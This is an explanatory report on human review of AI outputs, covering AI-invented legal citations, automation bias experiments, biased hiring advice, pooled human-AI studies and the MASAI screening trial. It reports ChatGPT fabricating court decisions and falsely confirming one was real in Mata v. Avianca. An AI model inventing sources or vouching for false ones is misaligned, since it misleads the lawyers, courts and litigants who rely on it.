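Requiring a human to make the final decision also does little if that person doesn't read the draft. *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a set of European Data Protection Supervisor slides for the Council of Europe's justice-efficiency body, states, "A signature is not oversight." In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern in one office and a law clerk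 in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Judges can also pass on lawyers' errors. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted. The order relied on cases that did not exist, and apparently neither the lawyer nor the judge had looked them up. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

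### Lawyers and invented citations

A language model can invent a court decision, including the case name, court, date and a convincing quotation. Lawyers already had a duty to check their sources. In US federal courts, for example, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims.

*Mata v. Avianca* drew wide attention in 2023 to the problem of lawyers citing cases invented by AI. In Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline, his lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and trusted its answer that it was. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable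 AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

Courts have since become much less patient. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court said that guidance alone was not enough and warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. A month later, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines were not deterring others.

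Penalties in later reports vary widely. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). In the same month, a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a dispute after finding that both had used AI (Amir's *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, 2026). Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

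The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing. The count leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. It also can't show whether penalties work, because the number of filings prepared with AI has grown too, so the total could rise even if failures per filing became rarer.

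People have still failed at this simple check hundreds of times, in part because it usually finds nothing. Suppose an AI tool gets 98% of its citations right and a brief has 20 of them. A careful lawyer would find no invented case in about two briefs out of three, and might start to skip the check when a deadline is close. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in plant operators watching for rare faults.

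Checking is easier to skip when lawyers work in teams. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with false citations, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). His signature was supposed to be a safeguard, but he had little time to check the brief. The lawyer who writes a brief and the one who signs it may also each rely on the other to check it.

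Professional penalties also don't apply to people who represent themselves, who account for many entries in Charlotin's database. They have no licence to lose and often no subscription to a legal database. A court can fine them or dismiss their claims, but they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case until the other side points it out.

A fine comes after the filing, so it works as a deterrent only if busy lawyers remember a small risk. A firm could instead refuse to file anything until a named person has opened every cited case in a legal database and saved a copy. Software can confirm that each case exists, but it is less dependable at determining whether a real case supports the argument, so somebody still has to read it.

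## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Most reviewers cannot look up the right answer the way a lawyer can look up a citation, because no database lists the correct diagnosis or the best job applicant. Their review reduces errors only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

### When review lowers the error rate

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Two kinds of error remain after review. The reviewer misses some of the AI's errors, which make up a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and changes some right outputs to wrong ones, which make up a share (1 − *e*)*w*. The error rate after review is the sum:

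*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of right ones:

| AI's error rate | AI errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The same reviewer, working equally well, reduces the errors of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and more than doubles those of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate, *e*, equals *w*/(*c* + *w*), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In this example, the break-even rate is about 3.2%. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to get wrong.

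The formula assumes only two possible answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. But a doctor choosing among 50 diagnoses can correctly reject the AI's suggestion and then pick another wrong diagnosis.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the AI's errors are all missed bleeds, the reviewer's are all false alarms, and a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Review of the 1% system would then cut total harm by about 40%, even though it more than doubles the number of errors. An argument against review that relies on the formula therefore needs to account for which kinds of errors the reviewer adds.

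A reviewer could also ignore the AI altogether. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, would catch 90% of its errors but overturn 10% of its correct answers. The final error rate would be 10% regardless of how accurate the AI was. Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI have to know when to trust it if they are to improve on its decisions.

### Automation bias and rare errors

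*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It reports that people show automation bias, accepting an output instead of checking it, even when they have better information that contradicts it.

Mental load makes the bias worse. The harder it is to verify an output, the more likely people are to trust it without good reason. High accuracy also makes the bias worse, because people who see a system as very reliable often stop examining its outputs critically. The catch rate therefore probably falls as the AI improves. The table above uses a constant rate of 60%, so its figure of 2.4% for the best system may be too optimistic.

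Rarity can also change people's answers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* had people decide, with AI advice, whether two photographs showed the same face. When mismatched pairs were rarer, their answers became biased, presumably towards calling a pair a match. A border officer who almost never meets an impostor faces the same difficulty.

Some deference is sensible, however. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they would disagree on 108 of 1,000 cases with two possible answers. The AI would be right in 99 of those disagreements. A reviewer who always deferred to the AI would make far fewer errors than one who never did, but would catch none of the AI's errors. To improve on the AI's decisions, the reviewer must be able to tell the nine cases where it is wrong from the 99 where it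 is right. The reviewer might do this by noticing that an image is blurred, or by knowing a fact about the patient that the AI did not have.

### Doctors working with a failing AI

A reviewer who usually defers to a good system needs to notice when it stops being good. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice this. They recruited 48 participants in Germany: 37.5% were final-year medical students, about 40% were resident physicians and 23% were more experienced doctors.

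Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was a working AI. The researchers told them it had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

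Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI alone would have scored 90% in the first block, so human involvement nearly doubled the error rate. Participants must have rejected correct advice on at least 9% of the sounds, even if they caught none of the AI's errors. In the last block, all of the AI's advice was wrong, so participants caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

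Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, 12.5% (six people) mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to judge each sound before seeing the advice, and could then revise their answer. Designers call this cognitive forcing, and the researchers had predicted that it would help people reject bad advice. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52% and the group that saw the advice first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

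The judge-first group's initial answers, given without the AI, stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but participants then changed some right answers to match wrong advice. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the machine. As an earlier section described, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag, so judging first may reduce the radiologist's legal risk more than it reduces the risk to the patient.

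*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* offers a partial explanation for why the timing of advice makes so little difference. It found that delaying the advice or making it optional could reduce reliance on wrong advice, but people also rejected more of the right advice or never looked at it, and overall accuracy stayed the same. In the formula's terms, both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate went up.

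Participants in the heart-sound trial had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, which might have exposed some of the errors. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the wrong advice. Few real faults make a system wrong every time. A smaller fault would be less harmful but harder to notice, and doctors in a busy clinic have less time to think than volunteers in a quiet room. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of the catch rate in any particular hospital. The finding that most people did not notice even a total failure is more likely to apply in hospitals.

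### Biased advice about people

A heart sound has a correct classification, but in hiring and lending an AI can favour one group without making an obvious mistake about any one applicant, so reviewers have less evidence of an error.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment on this problem by the European Commission's research centre. More than 500 members of the public first acted as applicants. To measure their value as employees, the researchers had them add up numbers for five minutes. To measure their reliability as borrowers, the researchers gave them money and let them choose how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. For each task, a "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs,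 and a "fair" model left them out.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women instead. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The warning about discrimination evidently did not stop the generic AI from influencing them.

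Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers are correcting bias, since these professionals still took on some of the AI's prejudice, and their own preferences influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it.

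A University of Washington study found much closer agreement with the AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job. Each time, participants chose three people to interview from a list of five. Four were equally qualified men, two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

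Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI was moderately biased towards either group, their choices showed the same bias. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

Differences between the two experiments could explain why one group agreed so much more often. The Washington participants chose among equally good candidates, so they gave up nothing by taking the advice. The professionals had their own money at stake and could see differences between applicants in education, income and interview score.

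The Washington design also shows why reviewing one file at a time is a weak defence against this kind of bias. A careful reviewer would find no error in any single choice between two equally qualified people, because either choice is defensible. The bias appears only when someone counts choices across many files. In a survey cited by HCAMag, 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they reject nobody without human review. Those organisations would need such a count to know whether the review prevents discrimination.

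Clinicians are susceptible to biased advice too. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this effect. Warnings may work somewhat better, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they reduced the bias people picked up from an AI.

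### What the pooled studies show

Results vary widely between experiments, so researchers have also combined them. The best-known analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which makes them a fair model of human review.

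On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

The result depended mainly on who was better to start with. Where people outperformed the AI, combining them brought a gain of 0.46 over the better one. Where the AI outperformed people, adding them brought a loss of 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

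| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, since only 10% of the final answers were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would also explain the results for hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and overrode the AI when it was right. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

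These experiments tested AI from before mid-2023. The systems have since improved much faster than the people reviewing them, so adding a person probably now makes results worse on more tasks.

A newer analysis gives more reason for hope about human reviewers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result to see whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answers.

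Human-AI combinations were 0.12 ahead of the better partner with such feedback and 0.17 behind without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in experiments that also explained the AI's outputs. In those, combinations were 0.30 ahead with feedback, although that estimate is also uncertain, and clearly behind, by 0.31, without it. Explanations may simply make the AI more persuasive until people learn how often it is wrong.

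None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do vary it. Good feedback is also hard to get in practice. A radiologist may see a follow-up scan, but a manager never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and an insurer's doctor hears about a wrong refusal only if the patient appeals. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained about this lack of information.

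Evidence on language models is still thin. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with these models, which found possible but very uncertain benefits that varied by task. In the trials of risk scores described in the previous section, seeing a score did not measurably reduce judges' errors, which fits the broader pattern.

### The case for leaving the reviewer out

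If an AI is much better than the available reviewer, requiring review may well harm the people it is supposed to protect. Medicine now provides strong examples, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

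Suppose one of those physicians had to approve each of the system's diagnoses for the difficult cases, 17% of which would be wrong. A generous assumption is that the physician could solve 36% of the cases the AI got wrong and always recognised when to step in. Even then, overturning just over 7% of the AI's right diagnoses would cancel the benefit. A physician who would have reached a different diagnosis in most cases would need a lot of restraint to stay below that rate.

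The comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, repeats TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, not generalists working alone. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the cases were also simulations, which could not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

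Earlier work at the same hospital used real cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed patients the emergency department had previously treated, and matched and often outperformed doctors. The objection about specialists is weaker here because most patients who arrive at an emergency department, or live far from any hospital, do not have a team of specialists available.

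In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2025) argues that current rules rely too much on individual clinicians to govern medical AI, a job they are poorly prepared for. In an interview with Michigan Law, he adds that clinicians are often not available. For example, a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work can't provide eye care in a town without an ophthalmologist if one has to check every answer.

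Price therefore wants developers to test how well some clinical AI tools work with little or no expert supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes his proposal that the FDA ask for such tests before approval, and that experts then spot-check the system or audit random samples of its work. This would move people from in the loop to over the loop. Where clinicians stay in the loop, Price wants hospitals to define their role and give them the training and support to perform it.

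His proposal is easier to defend than a general claim that AI no longer needs oversight, because he accepts that systems fail and disputes who should look for the failures. One such system detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but poorly elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's environment instead of signs of disease.

### What average accuracy leaves out

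One common reply is that doctors cannot tell from an AI's accuracy across a population whether it is right about the patient in front of them. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) give the example of software that detects pneumonia. A positive result could be correct or a false alarm, and doctors cannot tell which from the software's overall figures. Toma and Yusupov conclude that doctors must use clinical judgment to decide.

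Like the AI, a doctor who is right 80% of the time cannot identify which 20% of patients are the exceptions. The AI's inability to identify its own errors therefore supports human review only where the doctor has some way to recognise them, such as an examination that the software could not perform. Toma and Yusupov's argument is stronger for patients unlike those in the training data, because a doctor may recognise them as unusual when the software does not flag them.

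A better reason to keep a reviewer is that a system's average accuracy applies only while it works as it did when tested. MAI-DxO's 83% would mean little after a faulty update. The heart-sound trial provides some support for this argument. Doctors mostly failed to notice that the AI had broken down, but they still got 58% of the last ten sounds right, when following the AI would have got them all wrong.

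In the same trial, however, reviewers lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points while the AI was working well. On those figures, review would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were failing completely during more than about one case in eight. A safety officer who compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses could spot a breakdown of that size quickly and stop the system. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

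But Price's plan works only if the officer exists. As an earlier section described, many hospitals do little to monitor AI after deployment, and smaller ones often lack the staff. Those hospitals do not yet carry out the audits that the plan depends on. The order of the changes matters because a hospital that removed the reviewing doctor before organising the audits would have nobody in a position to notice a fault.

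Greater accuracy also cannot settle value judgments. In the Commission's experiment, leaving out gender and nationality lowered the models' measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. An employer must decide whether fairness justifies that loss. It can decide once, when it sets the system's limits, without asking a reviewer to decide again for every applicant.

Other value judgments differ from person to person. A patient with cancer may prefer fewer months at home to more months in hospital, and a judge may show mercy to a 19-year-old with a high risk score. Someone has to listen to that patient or defendant, make the choice and answer for it. This is a good reason to keep a person involved even when the AI predicts better, but making these choices is a different job from catching errors. A doctor can take responsibility for a treatment decision made with the patient without being the only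 safeguard against software faults that very few doctors would notice.

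## Setting up a review step that works

Anyone setting up a review step should first write down which errors the reviewer must prevent. Those errors affect how much time the reviewer needs, what the screen has to show and how to tell whether the review works. "Check the AI's output" is too vague. A benefits agency whose software recommends stopping payments might write, "No payment stops because the software used another person's income."

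The statement should also say which kind of error is worse. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, compares a bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud with a hospital that misses a breast cancer. The bank's error annoys a customer, while the hospital's may lead to a patient's death. The bank's reviewers should therefore look mainly for false alarms, and the hospital's for missed cancers.

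Human review cannot make up for a bad system. In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The checklist advises against deploying a system if people would have to intervene often to prevent harm.

### Choosing the form of review

The right form of review depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is before the output takes effect, and whether a person could see the error by looking at the case. There are six common forms:

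| Form of review | When it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Severe or permanent harm, few cases, enough time | Errors that reviewers can't see or accept out of habit |
| Veto within a time limit | The action can wait, but most outputs need no change | Anything nobody examines before time runs out |
| Deferral, in which the system passes uncertain cases to a person | Many cases, and a score that predicts errors well | Errors the system makes with confidence |
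| Two independent reviewers | A small number of very serious decisions | Errors that both overlook for the same reason |
| Random audit | Many decisions that someone can still correct | Most individual errors, and harm done before the audit |
| Appeal by the person affected | People can recognise an error and have time to object | Errors that people don't notice or can't afford to contest |

With a veto, a decision takes effect unless a reviewer objects, so the time limit must be longer than reviewers need to respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI agents that work inside AI companies, divides the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix. If a benefits system decides at midnight to stop payments and allows six hours for a veto, reviewers who start work at nine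 will be too late to use it. It would be safer for the system to wait for a reviewer's answer.

Approving every step is impractical when an AI agent takes hundreds of small ones. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes concentrating review on the steps with serious consequences, while there is still time to correct them. For example, an agent could look up a patient's records freely, but when a treatment was about to become hard to reverse, the agent would lose its permission to act until a clinician renewed it.

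Two reviewers help only if their mistakes differ. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If both miss the same errors, such as faint shadows on a scan, the second reviewer adds nothing. As with biometric matches, the second check adds most when neither reviewer sees the other's decision, which the EDPS calls parallel review. Someone then has to settle disagreements, because wrongful overrides nearly double if either reviewer can override the AI alone.

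An appeals process needs few resources because most people never appeal, but it therefore misses errors that nobody contests. A patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared, for example, doesn't know there is anything to appeal. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only if the patient has a reasonable alternative. Appeals are therefore useful alongside a check made before harm occurs, but they are a poor replacement for it.

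### Deciding which cases to send

Suppose an agency's AI makes 400 decisions a day and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer needs 4 minutes per case. The agency could have reviewers check every case, or defer to them only the 100 cases the AI is least certain about. Assume that these 100 cases contain 14 of the 20 errors, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in them, compared with 60% when they review everything. The higher catch rate is plausible because 14% of the deferred cases are wrong, compared with 5% of all cases, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert.

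| | Review all 400 | Defer 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 26.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| AI errors that reviewers see | 20 | 14 |
| AI errors caught | 12 | 11.2 |
| AI errors left | 8 | 8.8 |
| Errors added, if reviewers wrongly override 2% of right outputs | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Total errors after review | 15.6 | 10.5 |

Deferral catches almost as many errors in a quarter of the time. It also leaves fewer errors in total, because reviewers see fewer correct answers that they could wrongly change. Even if the catch rate stayed at 60%, about 13 errors would remain, still fewer than with full review. Uncertain cases are often harder, though, so the time saved could be smaller than it looks. At 8 minutes each, they would take about 13 hours.

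This benefit depends on how well the score selects cases that contain errors. If the score were no better than chance, the deferred quarter would contain only 5 errors, reviewers would catch 4, and about 18 would remain. Before relying on the score, an agency should therefore test it on past cases to see how many errors fall in the deferred group.

The score can come from a separate model instead of the AI's own confidence. In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) studied two AI models that estimate from ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They trained another model to predict how far off each estimate would be, and withheld estimates with a high predicted error. A stricter threshold is meant to make the remaining estimates more accurate, but leaves more scans for people to measure. Both AI models did badly on poor-quality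 views and on scans that used a contrast agent, so checking one against the other would have helped little with those scans.

People also need a way to send cases for review when the score did not select them. In a case study of prostate scans, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* recommends sending uncertain inputs to manual review automatically and having users refer a case to a radiologist when the image is poor or the output doesn't fit the scan.

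Neither route would reliably find the six confident errors the agency's AI makes among the 300 cases that nobody reviews, so the agency still needs a random audit. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, the agency would audit 30 of these cases a day. This would take 2 hours and bring total review time to under 9 hours, about a third of the time for full review. The audit would include a confident error on only about half of days, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the rate of such errors is still about 2%. If a faulty update raised that rate to 10%, the daily sample would contain about three errors, and the agency would probably notice within days.

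*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for SNAP, the US food aid programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, adding ordinary review still raised the number from 21 to 27. The simulation used assumed detection and correction rates, but its results suggest that a second route to review is useful even when the AI is very good at flagging errors.

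### MASAI: allocating radiologists by risk

The best real test of allocating reviewers by an AI score is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Because the score measured risk rather than the software's uncertainty, the second reader went to the scans most likely to show cancer.

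Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the other arrangements in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but they read each image before seeing the software's marks, which it provided only for scores of 8 and above. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. When two radiologists read a scan, the second could see the first's assessment, so the readings were not independent.

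*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's clear screening result and before her next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

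| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. An ecancer press release, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), says that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12%. That claim is too strong, because the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

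In the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, 7% of women in the AI group had the highest risk score, 10, and 208 of the 244 cancers found were in these women. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Leaving those women's scans to the software would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed up to six cancers. MASAI did not test this, and at least one person read every scan the software scored.

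A risk score can also miss some cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, no better than the older version. Under MASAI's rule, most women with interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader could not have found them all.

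Alternatively, the AI can flag extra cases for discussion without replacing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set risk score then went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This keeps the human readings free of the AI's influence but doesn't reduce the number of readings.

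MASAI tested one AI product and one brand of mammography machine, and all readings took place at one site, where most radiologists were experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the allocation of readers and how much from the marks on the images. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using the method. A region with less experienced radiologists should check its own results before assuming that one reader is enough.

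### Staffing the review

According to a medical commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, effective review requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. If reviewers lack any one of these, the others may achieve little.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to override it. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

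The EDPS adds the condition that reviewers' intentions fit their role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued, and many notices went out without proper review. The targets gave reviewers a reason to let wrong notices through, even if they had full authority to stop them.

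Extra work, like the legal risk described earlier, can discourage overrides. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To reject the flag, the doctor has to write a justification and reassure the patient. A hospital can reduce the difference in work by asking for a brief reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects a flag. Auditors could then compare those reasons.

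The EDPS checklist turns these conditions into practical controls. Four of them are especially useful:

- **A maximum workload per shift.** The checklist sets no number, so an organisation has to work it out. If a reviewer can concentrate for 6 hours a day and needs 4 minutes per case, the limit is 90 cases. The agency in the example would need five reviewers to check all 400 cases, but only two for the 100 deferred cases and the 30 audited ones.
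- **Power to stop the whole system.** A reviewer who sees the same error in ten files should be able to halt the system without fear of punishment, instead of correcting each file.
- **Seeded errors.** These are known wrong outputs placed among real ones to measure the catch rate and keep reviewers alert. The checklist recommends them only where they would not harm the people affected or reviewers' performance.
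- **Periodic decisions without AI.** These show whether reviewers can still do the task unaided. Someone who can't classify a case without the software is unlikely to notice when the software gets it wrong.

The checklist also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, giving them no other duties while they review, and reassessing the arrangements whenever the system changes. It is less useful for judging the quality of review, because an organisation could meet the workload item by setting a limit of 1,000 cases a shift, and no item sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

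Reviewers also need a method for choosing what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred, for example, to look for the AI's known weaknesses or check borderline grades. Telling reviewers which errors to look for therefore makes the job clearer and more bearable.

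Training should include real examples of the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias, but Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works. Training helps reviewers know what to look for, but an organisation still has to measure whether they catch the system's errors.

### What the screen should show

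The review screen should show the AI's output next to the evidence the reviewer needs to find the specific error they are checking for. If the risk is that the software used another person's income, the reviewer needs to see the name and identity number on the income record. An explanation of how the software weighed the income would not reveal the mistake.

Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on patient descriptions. When software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate.

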